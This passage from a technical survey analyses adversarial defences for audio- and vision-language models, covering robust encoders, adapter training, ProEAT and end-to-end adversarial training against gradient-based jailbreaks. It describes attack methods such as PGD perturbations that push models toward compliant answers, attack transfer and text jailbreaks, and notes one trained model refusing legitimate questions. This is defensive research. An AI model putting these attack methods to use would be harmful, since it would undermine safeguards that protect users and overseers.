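where $T$ is the number of frames and $D$ the number of values per frame. Activations are larger in some layers than in others, so the formula divides by $\sigma_\ell^2$, the typical squared size of an activation at that layer in the original encoder. This scale stays fixed during training. Otherwise, the encoder could reduce its measured displacement just by inflating its activations.

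A smooth maximum then combines the $L$ layers into one number:

$$\mathrm{LSE}_\beta=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}e^{\beta d_\ell}\Big].$$

Mousavi and colleagues set $\beta=30$, which gives most of the weight to the least stable layer. For example, if two layers have displacements of 0.1 and 0.5, the formula gives 0.48, whereas a plain average gives 0.3. The inner attack maximises the formula's value with ten PGD steps, and training minimises it.

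The remaining term is an anchor, which penalises differences between the new encoder's clean features and the original's at every layer. Without it, the encoder could become stable by shrinking its activations, as happened when the researchers removed the anchor. The features moved 93% less, but the classifiers lost 18.7 points of clean accuracy and 30.3 points of robust accuracy compared with the full objective. The whole stage used 100 hours of unlabelled speech.

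For each new task, the developer keeps the encoder frozen and trains the layer weights and the classifier on clean, labelled speech. A second stage, which needs no adversarial examples, then retrains only the classifier to widen its margin. Ordinary classification training doesn't reliably widen the margin, because multiplying all of a classifier's weights by a constant raises its confidence without moving any boundary.

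The evaluation covered keyword spotting, intent classification, speaker identification and emotion recognition. Perturbations had to be at least 30 decibels below the speech, which means they had at most a thousandth of its energy. Mousavi and colleagues ran four white-box attacks through the encoder and classifier together, two of them designed for this defence, and counted an example as robust only if the classifier was right under all four.

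Across the 12 combinations of encoder and task, the first stage raised robust accuracy by an average of 46.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1. The second stage raised robust accuracy by another 4.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by another 1.1. A FARE-style baseline, which stabilised only the final layer, raised robust accuracy by about 25 points. For Wav2Vec2, some alternatives were stronger on average over the four tasks.

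| Training for Wav2Vec2 Large | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.1% | 2.4% |
| FARE-style, last layer only | 82.8% | 25.6% |
| All layers | 84.0% | 46.1% |
| All layers, then a wider classifier margin | 82.9% | 50.4% |
| All layers, then adversarial training of the classifier | 80.9% | 53.1% |
| Adversarial training of encoder and classifier for each task | 81.6% | 63.0% |

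Training everything for each task still gave an average robust accuracy 12.6 points higher than reusing the encoder with the wider margin. But it took 10.7 GPU-hours per task, while reuse took 18.9 once for the encoder and 0.37 for each new classifier, so reuse takes fewer GPU-hours in total for two or more tasks. Robust accuracy also varied widely between tasks. With the wider margin, it was 67.4% for keywords but only 29.6% for emotions.

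The all-layer method's advantage over the FARE-style baseline, which trains on the last layer only, may not carry over to audio-language models. Many of these models use only the encoder's last layer, and in the Wav2Vec2 measurements, that layer moved least under last-layer training. The baseline did worse on the classification tasks because the classifiers also used earlier layers, most of which moved more. It could be just as good for an adapter that uses only the last layer.

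A more general problem is that all of these results come from classifiers, and none of the tests included a generated answer, a harmful request or a refusal. Even on clean audio, an encoder's ranking with a simple classifier or projection can be a poor predictor of how well it works inside a larger model. *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (2026) describes an encoder that beat Whisper-family encoders in such comparisons but scored 16 points lower than one of them on a retrieval measure when both fed a frozen language model. Differences in size and earlier training may explain part of the reversal. Still, a robustness gain measured with a linear classifier is only a reason to test the encoder in an audio-language model.

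### Perturbations that transfer to fine-tuned copies

Developers often fine-tune a public speech model on their own data. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested in *TransferBreaker* whether this protects the private copy from attackers who have only the public original. They fine-tuned four public speech recognisers, including two versions of Whisper, on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They then computed perturbations on the public originals and tested them on the fine-tuned copies.

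Fine-tuning gave little protection. The copies had an average word error rate of 16.4% on clean speech and 92.6% on speech perturbed in this way. The perturbations still transferred after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

Their defence, TransferBreaker, trains the copy on clean recordings and on two kinds of perturbed ones. For half of the perturbed recordings, the attack runs on the frozen public model. For the other half, it starts with the public model's gradients and gradually shifts to those of the copy. The loss asks for a correct transcript in every case and includes a further term,

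$$\frac{1}{d}\big\|h_t(x+\delta)-h_b(x)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $h_t$ is an internal representation in the copy, $h_b$ the corresponding one in the public model, and $d$ the number of values compared. This is FARE's distance, with a perturbation that comes from a different attack. For Whisper-medium in Polish, including the term lowered the word error rate under transferred attack from 28.4% to 24.2%.

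Across all models and languages, TransferBreaker reduced that error rate from 92.6% to 27.8%. Standard adversarial training, which computes fresh perturbations on the copy itself, reduced it only to 42.8%. On clean audio, the error rate was 18.9% with TransferBreaker and 20.3% with standard adversarial training, both somewhat worse than the 16.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

This ranking is consistent with the earlier finding that training on borrowed perturbations is a poor defence against a white-box attacker. Nafez and colleagues assumed that the attacker lacks the private copy's weights, so they could concentrate on perturbations that work on the public model. Attackers who knew the method could do better by training their own substitute for the copy in the same way. Perturbations computed on such substitutes still produced error rates of 37% to 49% across the six combinations of model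 and language that the researchers tested. An attacker with the actual weights would presumably do at least as well.

The study also differs from encoder-only training because it updated whole recognisers and counted transcription errors rather than jailbreaks. It provides evidence that attacks developed on a public model can still work on models fine-tuned from it. Developers who fine-tune a public audio encoder inside their own model should expect the same vulnerability until someone shows otherwise.

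Robustness to small additions to the waveform also doesn't reliably extend to other kinds of attack. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial training cut Whisper-small's word error rate under a transferred PGD attack from 61% to 9%, but the rate was still 71% when the attack altered speech features and resynthesised the recording.

### When a robust audio encoder would fit

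A drop-in encoder has to imitate the one it replaces, so a robust Whisper would be a candidate for models built on Whisper but not for Qwen3-Omni, which uses AuT.

Belonging to the same family is also not enough if developers kept training the encoder inside the model, as they did with Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. The same problem applies to xVox-Audio-Captioner, because Qiu and colleagues report that the last stage of its training updates every part of the model. *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025), a survey of ways to connect speech and language models, notes that studies differ on whether they fine-tune the speech encoder.

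A developer can instead take the encoder out of the finished model and use it as the frozen reference. Schlarmann and colleagues propose this for vision-language models whose encoders have changed during training. The resulting encoder still fits the model's adapter and backbone, so neither needs retraining, but it is made for that model only.

The adapter must also take its input from the layers that adversarial training has stabilised. *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (2025) describes an audio-language model whose adapter uses layers 8, 16, 24 and 32 of Whisper-large-v3. Training with FARE on the last layer alone would leave the other three inputs without direct protection. The all-layer objective, or a version of it restricted to these four layers, is a more natural choice. The model can also use Whisper's decoder to transcribe speech, so a replacement encoder would have to work with that decoder too.

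A model can take features from more than one point in the same encoder's output. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) reuses the frozen audio encoder of Qwen2.5-Omni in a model for comparing text, images, video and audio. It uses the 3,584 values per frame that come after the encoder's projection, because they worked better than the 1,280 values before it. A projection can stretch some directions more than others, so small movement before it doesn't ensure small movement after it. The safest place to measure displacement during training is therefore the point where the receiving model takes the features.

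| Model | Encoder | Did developers train it further inside the model? | Prospects for a robust copy of the public encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | Whisper-large-v3 | No | Good, if layers 8, 16, 24 and 32 all stay close to the original |
| xVox-Audio-Captioner | Whisper-large-v3 | Yes | Poor; the reference should be the finished model's encoder |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Parakeet | Yes | Poor, for the same reason |

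"Drop-in" can also mean only that an encoder's output has the shape the adapter expects. Qiu and colleagues call their Whisper-AuT encoder a drop-in replacement for Whisper, but they trained it to caption speech, music and other sounds, with no loss term to keep its features close to Whisper's. The adapter and backbone would probably have to learn the new features. Qiu and colleagues propose the encoder as a better starting point for training an audio-language model, but they haven't yet tested it in one. A robust encoder could also serve as a starting point, but that gives up the advantage of leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

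### One shared encoder, one shared weakness

If many models use the same encoder, an attacker can study it once and try the resulting attack on all of them. Schlarmann and colleagues saw attacks transfer this way between models that shared the original CLIP encoder. Images they perturbed to fool OpenFlamingo lowered LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 25.5, although the two models have different backbones. Images perturbed to fool LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3.

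Audio-language models are vulnerable in the same way. Ziv and colleagues' encoder-only attack on Qwen2-Audio succeeded on 73% to 93% of recordings, depending on the chosen phrase. They recommend adversarially training the encoder as one defence.

Using a different encoder from the one an attack was optimised against offers some protection. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) optimised a perturbation against the audio encoder of VideoLLaMA2, which takes sound and video. The cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features fell to 0.50 on that encoder but stayed at 0.62 or higher on three others. The perturbation was about as loud as the original sound, so some disturbance of every encoder was to be expected.

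In the CLIP experiments, FARE encoders removed most of the transferred damage, and LLaVA scored at least 105 on the transferred images with either one. But the perturbations were computed on models with the original CLIP. If the robust encoder became popular, attackers would compute perturbations on it instead, which Schlarmann and colleagues' transfer test didn't cover. The TransferBreaker results with substitute models suggest that such an attack would be weaker than one on an undefended model, but far from harmless.

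For a developer who would otherwise use the public Whisper, a robust version looks like an improvement, because the model already shares its encoder with many others and the replacement would be harder to attack. The case is weaker for a developer with a private encoder, who would gain robustness by switching but would also give attackers a public copy of the encoder to work on. Making the private encoder robust, with its own features as the reference, would avoid that exposure but require another training run.

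### What an encoder cannot do

An encoder trained with FARE can at best make a perturbed request look to the backbone like the clean one. If it did this perfectly, then $E_\phi(x+\delta)$ would equal $E_{\phi_0}(x)$, and the model would give every answer $y$ the same probability as it did for the clean recording:

$$P_\theta\big(y\mid A_\psi(E_\phi(x+\delta))\big)=P_\theta\big(y\mid A_\psi(E_{\phi_0}(x))\big).$$

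Even an encoder that removed the effect of every perturbation would leave the backbone's answers to clean speech unchanged, so the quality of the defence depends on how safe those answers are. In the jailbreak that Chen and colleagues examined, the perturbation caused nearly all of Qwen2-Audio's harmful answers, so such an encoder would stop almost the whole attack. LLaMA-Omni already gave harmful answers to many unperturbed requests, and the encoder would not prevent those. The same limit appears in a vision-language model, LLaVA, which gave 13 harmful answers out of 40 with a FARE encoder and no perturbation.

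A faithful encoder doesn't help against jailbreaks that rely on wording, either. The encoder should pass on the wording accurately, and the backbone has to recognise the request as harmful.

No encoder will remove perturbations perfectly, and the anchor that makes the encoder reusable probably also limits how robust it can become. Whether the remaining change in its output matters depends on the backbone's refusal margin, which FARE's loss doesn't measure.

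A developer could address this by attaching the frozen backbone during training and having the inner attack maximise the chance of a compliant answer. The encoder might then learn to protect the feature directions that matter for refusal, or to map harmful speech to features that make the backbone refuse more firmly. But the refusal would still come from the backbone, and an encoder tuned to one backbone's refusals would be less likely to work well with another.

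## Training the adapter

The adapter is an appealing target for adversarial training because it is small and most information about a recording passes through it on the way to the backbone. In xVox-Audio-Captioner, the adapter has less than 1% as many weights as the encoder. Training only the adapter also leaves the model's answers to text-only requests unchanged.

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have adversarially trained only the adapter of an audio-language model. Researchers have defended these models in other ways, such as editing activations inside the encoder or backbone while the model runs (*SPIRIT*, 2025) or changing how the model learns to reason (*Rebellion*). The closest evidence comes from vision-language models, whose adapter is usually called a projector.

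Training the adapter alone on clean audio, by contrast, is routine. *FireRedAudio* (2026) describes a first stage that trains only the adapter, because a randomly initialised adapter could otherwise disrupt the pretrained parts on either side. In *Alignment Is All You Need*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained only a two-layer adapter and, on audio benchmarks, matched or beat several models that had much heavier training. As training targets, they used the backbone's own responses to a text description or transcript of the recording.

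An adversarial version would need only an inner attack added to that loss:

$$\min_\psi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}-\log P_\theta\big(y\mid A_\psi(E_\phi(x+\delta))\big)\Big].$$

For a harmful spoken request, the target $y$ could be the backbone's refusal of the transcript. Training would update only $\psi$, the adapter's weights.

### ProEAT's two kinds of training

ProEAT (renamed E²AT in a later version) is a defence for vision-language models from March 2025. It first trains the projector to keep its output stable, then trains the projector and backbone together to refuse. SafeMLLM, the method in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, also updates the adapter along with the backbone.

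For the projector, PGD looks for the image perturbation that moves the projected features furthest from their clean values. Training then reduces the mean squared error between the two. In the notation used for audio, the loss is

$$L_{\text{proj}}(\psi;x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|A_\psi(E_\phi(x+\delta))-A_\psi(E_\phi(x))\big\|_2^2 .$$

This loss resembles FARE's but lacks the frozen reference, so the projector could bring it to zero by giving the same output for every image. ProEAT relies on joint training on ordinary conversations to keep the projector useful.

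The joint stage uses 520 harmful questions from AdvBench, each paired with an ImageNet picture. PGD perturbs the picture to make a compliant answer more likely, and a text attack called GCG searches for a string of tokens to append to the question. Training teaches the model to refuse these questions despite both attacks and to keep answering ordinary ones.

ProEAT sets the balance between these two aims automatically. It keeps a moving average of each loss, $M_{\text{normal}}$ and $M_{\text{adv}}$, and gives the adversarial loss the weight

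$$W_{\text{adv}}=\frac{M_{\text{adv}}}{M_{\text{normal}}+M_{\text{adv}}}.$$

Each loss is weighted by its share of the sum of the two average losses. If the averages are 1.5 for the adversarial loss and 0.5 for the ordinary one, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so training focuses on whichever loss is higher. Upper and lower limits on the weights prevent either loss from dominating.

A further term compares both losses with those of a reference model and is meant to keep behaviour close to that model's. As written, it probably doesn't, because it subtracts the reference model's losses, which don't depend on the weights being trained. If the reference is frozen and $W$ is treated as a constant when taking the gradient, the term only makes each update larger by a fixed factor.

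### Does the projector matter more than the encoder?

The ProEAT paper concludes that adversarially training the projector helps more than adversarially training the encoder. It compares projector training with the robust FARE encoder on LLaVA, using two attacks. With FARE, the attack success rate was 34% for FigStep and 25% for query-relevant images, compared with 4% and 16% with projector training. In the paper's main comparison of defences, the rates for undefended LLaVA were 36% and 32%.

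These attacks are a poor test of the claim because neither is a gradient-based perturbation. FigStep puts the harmful instruction into the image as readable text. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) classes it as a structure-based attack, separate from perturbation-based ones. Query-relevant images show the harmful subject of a request, while the accompanying text looks harmless. A FARE encoder should encode such images faithfully, so its small effect on FigStep is unsurprising.

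The projector's loss also treats the clean image as the correct input, so it gives no direct reason for FigStep to fail. The trained projector may have conveyed written text less well, or the backbone may have learned to refuse. Safety fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse without any perturbations. In the same comparison of defences, a LLaVA model fine-tuned on VLGuard's safe and unsafe question-answer pairs gave no harmful answers to either attack.

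The results for Bunny, a smaller vision-language model, allow a closer look at the projector's contribution.

| Bunny on the same benchmark | FigStep success | Query-relevant success | Average over five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 42% | 15% | 27% |
| Training without projector optimisation | 32% | 5% | 9% |
| Full method, one epoch | 23% | 2% | 7% |
| One epoch, no image perturbations | 14% | 14% | 27% |

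Most of the reduction in average attack success remained without projector optimisation. The projector seems to account for about half of the improvement on FigStep, but training with no image perturbations gave an even lower FigStep rate, 14%, and training with fixed loss weights gave 5%. The drop from 32% to 23% is weak evidence for the projector because unrelated changes to the recipe move the result this much.

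The reported figures for LLaVA also vary between comparisons, even where the accuracy on ordinary questions is identical.

| Comparison in which the trained LLaVA appears | FigStep success | Query-relevant success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different defences | 18% | 0% | 57.7% |
| Different perturbation limits, at 8/255 | 4% | 16% | 57.7% |
| Different attacks during training | 7% | 27% | 57.7% |

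The middle row has the same attack success rates as the projector in the comparison with FARE. Its accuracy matches that of the jointly trained model, so the comparison may attribute some of the effect of training the backbone to the projector. For Bunny, the main results report near-zero attack success and 54.7% accuracy. But in the results by epoch, accuracy was 54.7% after the first epoch, when FigStep still succeeded 17% of the time. Attack success fell to near zero later, when accuracy was 52.7% and then 51.3%.

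A different experiment suggests the encoder matters a great deal. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports fitting the same kind of simple projection from several image encoders into CLIP's feature space. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the encoders with large-scale adversarial training were consistently more robust than the others. This test did use gradient-based perturbations, but it measured image classification, so it doesn't settle the question for jailbreaks either.

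### The adaptive attacks

ProEAT's developers also tested the trained LLaVA against three attacks, assuming the attacker knows about the defence. Out of 100 attempts per attack, successes fell from 98 to 8 for GCG, from 100 to 8 for AutoDAN and from 68 to 2 for BAP.

GCG and AutoDAN change only the text, so their failure is evidence about the backbone. BAP comes from *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt*. Promptfoo's *Bi-Modal Adversarial Jailbreak* (2024) explains that it combines an image perturbation that works across requests with text that a language model repeatedly rewrites. BAP is therefore the only one of the three that tests resistance to image perturbations, and even when it fails, the backbone might be refusing because of the rewritten text.

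The description of the test doesn't give BAP's perturbation limit or number of steps, or explain how the attack uses knowledge of the defence, so the attack's strength is unclear. Schlarmann and colleagues found that a short attack can make a model look safer than it is.

No result shows how well training the projector alone defends against a white-box image attack. An experiment could test this by training only the projector, keeping the typed harmful request fixed, and optimising only the image perturbation through the whole model. The same design would work for audio, with the perturbation confined to the waveform.

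### What an adapter can remove

An adapter can only work with the features the encoder gives it. A small invented example shows what it can do with them.

Suppose the encoder summarises each request as two numbers, $h=(c,n)$. The first, $c$, represents the content and is 3 for a harmful request and −3 for a harmless one. The second, $n$, carries no speech content and is always 0 on clean recordings. The adapter computes $e=c+2n$, and the backbone refuses if $e$ is positive. Training on clean speech did not correct the factor of 2, because it had no effect on $e$ when $n$ was 0.

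Adversarial training could set that factor to 0, leaving $e=c$.

| Recording | Features $(c,n)$ | Original adapter | Adapter that ignores $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, clean | (−3, 0) | −3, answers | −3, answers |
| Harmful, clean | (3, 0) | 3, refuses | 3, refuses |
| Harmful, $n$ perturbed | (3, −2) | −1, complies | 3, refuses |
| Harmful, $c$ perturbed | (−1, 0) | −1, complies | −1, complies |

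The new adapter stops the attack on $n$ completely and changes nothing on clean speech. It doesn't help when the perturbation moves $c$.

Turning down the content coordinate would not solve this. Let the adapter multiply $c$ by a factor $a$ between 0 and 1, and let an attacker move $c$ by up to $r$. The largest error, compared with the clean value, is

$$\max_{|\delta|\le r}|a(c+\delta)-c|=(1-a)|c|+ar .$$

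This error is linear in $a$ with slope $r-|c|$, so it is smallest at $a=0$ or $a=1$. The adapter should leave the coordinate unchanged ($a=1$) if the attacker can move it by less than its clean size, and erase it ($a=0$) if the attacker can move it by more. With $c=3$ and $r=2$, the adapter keeps the coordinate, and the perturbed value stays at 1 or above, so the model refuses. With $r=4$, the best choice under this loss is to erase the coordinate, so the backbone receives the same value for every request.

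A larger, nonlinear adapter faces a similar limit. If a perturbation gives a harmful request exactly the same features as a harmless one, any adapter must produce the same output for both. Only the encoder could have distinguished the two requests, because it receives the waveforms, which still differ.

A real linear adapter with matrix $A$ ignores a feature direction $u$ of length 1 if $A$ is replaced with $A(I-uu^\top)$. This subtracts $Au(u^\top h)$ from the embedding of a clean input with features $h$, which is a small change if clean speech has little component along $u$. The method works to the extent that attacks rely on such directions, which nobody has measured for audio jailbreaks.

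The closest audio evidence concerns frequencies and is discouraging. Chen and colleagues found that 23% of their jailbreak's energy was below 1 kHz, which also holds much of the energy of speech. In a pilot with 20 requests, they confined the perturbation to random halves of the spectrum and optimised it again, and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time on average. When they confined it to one or two selected bands, it succeeded between 0% and 40% of the time. To stop an attacker who adapts, a defender would apparently have to block most of the spectrum, which would also remove most of the speech.

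Chen and colleagues removed frequencies from the perturbation alone, which a real filter could not do because it receives the speech and perturbation mixed together. They warn that a real filter might suppress useful speech. *SPIRIT* reports that standalone denoisers removed acoustic cues, which made speech recognition and conversation worse. An adapter trained on speech tasks could be more selective than a denoiser, but it faces the same trade-off between removing the perturbation and preserving useful speech.

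Training toward refusals can also lower attack success. In the example, the adapter could add 2 to every output. Harmful requests would then score 5 and harmless ones −1, so an attacker would have to move the output further to get compliance. However, harmless requests would be only 1 away from a refusal. ProEAT had a similar problem when training used one fixed refusal sentence. Both image attacks then failed completely on LLaVA, but the model refused some legitimate questions, and its accuracy was 50.5%, compared with 57.7% when trained on varied answers.

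### What changes with audio

ProEAT's projector can discard part of the image without losing the harmful question, because the question arrives as text. But an audio adapter that damages the speech may lower attack success only because the backbone no longer receives a clear request. Comparing the model's transcripts before and after training would help detect this.

Audio adapters often shorten the sequence as well. Zhou and colleagues merge between two and eight encoder frames into one vector, giving the backbone 6.25 to 12.5 vectors per second, so each vector covers 80 to 160 milliseconds. Their adapter processes each group separately, so unlike the encoder's attention layers, it cannot use the rest of the sentence to separate speech from perturbation in a feature.

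Merging frames reduces random noise but protects much less against an attacker. Suppose an adapter averages four frames, each of which has moved by a distance of 1. The average moves by about 0.5 if the movements are independent and random, but by 1 if the attacker can make all four frames move in the same direction. Averaging cancels movements that alternate between frames, but it also removes equally fast changes in the speech.

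A plain averaging layer has no weights to train, so adversarial training can change only the mapping before or after it. A learned merging layer could learn to give less weight to the combinations of neighbouring frames that a perturbation moves most, provided that they aren't needed to represent the speech. The inner attack should measure displacement after the merging, since the backbone receives the merged sequence.

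In DeSTA2.5-Audio, the adapter draws on four encoder layers, and adversarial training might make it rely more on the most stable ones. But the transcript from Whisper's decoder bypasses the adapter, so training the adapter would not protect against a perturbation that corrupts the transcript.

### Why each pair of models needs its own adapter

An adapter maps one encoder's features into one backbone's embedding space. It won't fit a backbone whose embeddings have a different width. Matching widths are not enough to make it work, because the same coordinates can represent different things in different models.

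Zhou and colleagues moved from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to the newer Qwen3-8B with the same training recipe. They still had to train an adapter for the new backbone, which they also used to generate the training answers. Schlarmann and colleagues note that developers could compensate for a robust encoder's changed features by retraining the part that connects vision and language.

Covering every combination of three encoders and four backbones would require twelve robust adapters. Three robust encoders could cover the same twelve models if each produced features close enough to those of the original encoder. Adapter training therefore better suits a developer who wants to protect one finished model and can repeat the training whenever the encoder or backbone changes.

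## Training a speech model end to end on perturbed speech

Only one published experiment seems to have trained an audio-language model on perturbed speech to make it resist gradient-based jailbreaks. In *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025) ran the attack used in training through the whole model, from waveform to answer, and trained the model to refuse despite it. Under a 50-step attack, the larger of their two models gave safe answers to 71.2% of harmful requests, compared with 48.5% after ordinary safety fine-tuning. This is the most direct audio evidence available, but the test was small and the paper leaves some doubt about which parts of the model the training changed.

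### The forerunner: jailbreaks and added noise

The set-up comes from *SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by an overlapping team at Amazon. The team built several models that answer spoken questions and then tried to jailbreak them. The encoder was a 24-layer, 300-million-parameter Conformer, which combines attention with convolution. Two convolutional layers shortened its output and passed it to a language model, either Google's FLAN-T5-XL (3 billion parameters) or Mistral-7B.

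The attack used PGD steps to make the model begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here is how to rob a bank". Within 100 steps, it drew unsafe answers to more than 90% of the requests that each of four models had originally handled safely. The perturbations averaged 62 to 68 decibels below the speech, or less than a millionth of its energy. Random noise succeeded on at most 7.3% of requests.

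All four models had frozen encoders with the same design and pretraining, but a perturbation made for one model worked on another at most 19.5% of the time. Schlarmann and colleagues found that perturbations transferred much better between vision-language models that shared CLIP. One likely reason is that Peri and colleagues stopped each attack as soon as the model gave a harmful answer, so the perturbation was only just strong enough to work on the model it was made for.

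At that time, the team considered adversarial training impractical for large language models because of the compute it takes. Instead, they added random noise to every recording to drown out the perturbation. With noise 24 decibels below the speech, attack success on a FLAN-T5 model fell from 90.9% to 2.5%. An attacker who knew about the noise raised attack success back to 68.2%, but needed a perturbation only 10 decibels quieter than the speech. The model gave helpful answers to 42 of 100 harmless questions without noise, and to 30 or 35 with it, depending on the noise level.

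### How the training works

Alexos and colleagues used the same kind of model with two sizes of FLAN-T5, 800 million and 3 billion parameters. Each model first learned to transcribe 960 hours of audiobooks, then spent 200 epochs (passes over the data) learning to answer spoken questions. Adversarial training ran for another 100 epochs, alternating between perturbed harmful requests and unperturbed benign questions.

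Each harmful recording $x$ comes with a compliant answer $y_{\text{aff}}$ and a refusal $y_{\text{ref}}$. The inner attack starts at $x^0=x$ and repeats

$$x^{i+1}=x^i-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^i,\,y_{\text{aff}};\,w),$$

which makes the compliant answer more likely at each step. After $N$ steps, training updates the weights to lower $L(x^N,\,y_{\text{ref}};\,w)$, so the model learns to refuse the recording that the attack has just pushed toward compliance. The step size $\alpha$ was 0.001, and $N$ was 30 for the small model and 50 for the large one. In a benign epoch there is no attack, and the model trains on helpful answers.

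This differs slightly from the standard min-max problem, in which the attack raises the same loss that training lowers. An attack that only made one particular refusal less likely might produce a refusal in different words. Optimizing the attack for compliance avoids this and matches what a real attacker wants.

The paper's prose is a better guide to repeating the work than its notation. The one-line objective uses the compliant answer in the training step as well, which would teach the model to comply. The pseudocode runs an adversarial epoch whenever the epoch number is divisible by a setting fixed at 1, so it would never run a benign epoch. These look like errors in the write-up, because the text describes alternating epochs and refusal targets, and the results depend on the amount of benign data.

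The harmful training set has 6,600 recordings, averaging about two seconds each and totalling four hours. Alexos and colleagues took harmful questions and refusals from four text collections and voiced them with two speech synthesisers, using between 2 and 26 speakers per question. The benign set has 160,000 question-answer pairs and 150 hours of synthetic speech, from which they also drew random subsets of 50 and 25 hours.

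### How loud the perturbations were

The inner attack has no projection step, so only the number and size of the steps limit the perturbation. Fifty steps of 0.001 can move a sample by up to 0.05. Alexos and colleagues justify omitting projection by reporting that the attack is barely perceptible even without it, with a signal-to-noise ratio above 50 decibels.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the largest step size. Suppose samples run from −1 to 1 and the speech has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1. The first step moves practically every sample by 0.001, so the ratio is already

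$$20\log_{10}\frac{0.1}{0.001}=40\ \text{decibels},$$

and later steps will usually lower it. SpeechGuard's steps were a hundred times smaller, which gives 80 decibels after one step and fits the 62 to 68 that Peri and colleagues measured at the end. The 50-decibel claim may apply only to the smaller steps that Alexos and colleagues also tested, or their recordings may use a different scale. If neither is true, their headline result is about perturbations that a listener could probably hear.

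### Which weights the training changed

"End to end" describes the attack, whose gradient passes through every part of the model. Training may have updated only some of those parts. Alexos and colleagues report using LoRA with rank 16 and a scaling constant of 10, but they don't say which modules they applied it to.

LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

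$$W'=W+\tfrac{10}{16}BA.$$

When $W$ is a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. Training adjusts the 65,536 numbers in $A$ and $B$ and keeps the 4.2 million in $W$ fixed.

The team's earlier papers suggest that these matrices were in the language backbone. Peri and colleagues put LoRA there in SpeechGuard, with the same rank and scaling constant. They froze the pretrained encoder and trained the convolutional layers, the LoRA matrices and a set of weights for mixing the encoder's layers. Das, Dingliwal and colleagues (2024) did the same in *SpeechVerse*, which introduced the architecture. They did so to save compute and to keep the backbone from forgetting what it had learned.

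SpeechGuard trained about 27 million weights when the language model was FLAN-T5-XL, probably most of them in the adapter. The adapter's two convolutional layers would contain about 17 million weights ($3\times768\times2048+3\times2048\times2048$) if each layer's output is as wide as FLAN-T5-XL's word embeddings, as the SpeechVerse design suggests. That would leave roughly 10 million for LoRA.

| Modules updated in adversarial training | Placement | How likely |
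|---|---|---|
| LoRA in the backbone | Backbone only | Likely |
| LoRA in the backbone, plus the convolutional layers | Adapter and backbone | Likely |
| LoRA in the encoder as well | Whole model | Possible, but a departure from both earlier papers |

So the encoder probably didn't change. In that case, the gains came from the backbone, and perhaps the adapter, learning to tolerate the effects of perturbations that the unprotected encoder passed on. If the layer-mixing weights were trainable, the model could also have learned to rely more on the encoder layers whose outputs change least under perturbation.

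### Results under attack

Alexos and colleagues tested each model on 66 harmful requests held out of training. Their comparison models had either no separate safety stage or 100 epochs of safety fine-tuning on the same harmful recordings without perturbations. The table shows how many requests received safe answers under a 50-step attack with a step size of 0.001.

| Training | Benign speech | Small model (800M) | Large model (3B) |
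|---|---|---|---|
| No separate safety stage | 150 hours | 3 of 66 (4.5%) | 8 of 66 (12.1%) |
| Safety fine-tuning | 150 hours | 5 of 66 (7.6%) | 32 of 66 (48.5%) |
| Adversarial training | 25 hours | 17 of 66 (25.8%) | 12 of 66 (18.2%) |
| Adversarial training | 50 hours | 22 of 66 (33.3%) | 40 of 66 (60.6%) |
| Adversarial training | 150 hours | 13 of 66 (19.7%) | 47 of 66 (71.2%) |

Safety fine-tuning helped the large model a good deal but barely helped the small one. Adversarial training helped both, but even at its best the small model still gave unsafe answers to two thirds of the requests. The paper's abstract reports a relative improvement of 45% to 300% over safety fine-tuning. The 300% figure comes from the small model and is so large mostly because that model started at 7.6%.

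The large model kept its advantage at every step size.

| Step size, 50 steps | No separate safety stage | Safety fine-tuning | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 41.5% | 81.2% | 93.9% |
| 0.0001 | 40.9% | 78.8% | 93.9% |
| 0.0002 | 28.8% | 74.2% | 87.9% |
| 0.0005 | 16.7% | 60.6% | 77.3% |
| 0.001 | 12.1% | 48.5% | 71.2% |

The steady decline is some evidence that training did not merely hide the gradient. If it had, larger steps might have worked no better than small ones, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed.

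The results for small steps may overstate how well the defence works, though. In SpeechGuard, attacks with steps of 0.00001 drew unsafe answers to more than 90% of the requests that had initially been answered safely, on models that combined the same kind of encoder with FLAN-T5-XL. Here, even the model with no safety stage still gave safe answers 41.5% of the time against steps five times as large. SpeechGuard allowed 100 steps rather than 50 and used different requests, read aloud by people, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. Still, an attacker who took more small steps could probably do better than the top rows suggest.

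### The effect of benign data

Adversarial training worked much better on the large model with 150 hours of benign speech than with 25. With 25 hours, the model reached 18.2%, well below the 48.5% it reached with plain safety fine-tuning. The small model did best with 50 hours, and Alexos and colleagues suggest that it may have overfitted with more.

The small model's peak is weak evidence for that explanation. With 66 requests, the difference between 22 safe answers and 13 could be due to chance, and the paper reports no repeat training runs. The large model's jump from 12 safe answers to 40 is too big to dismiss in the same way, although a single unlucky training run could explain the low figure.

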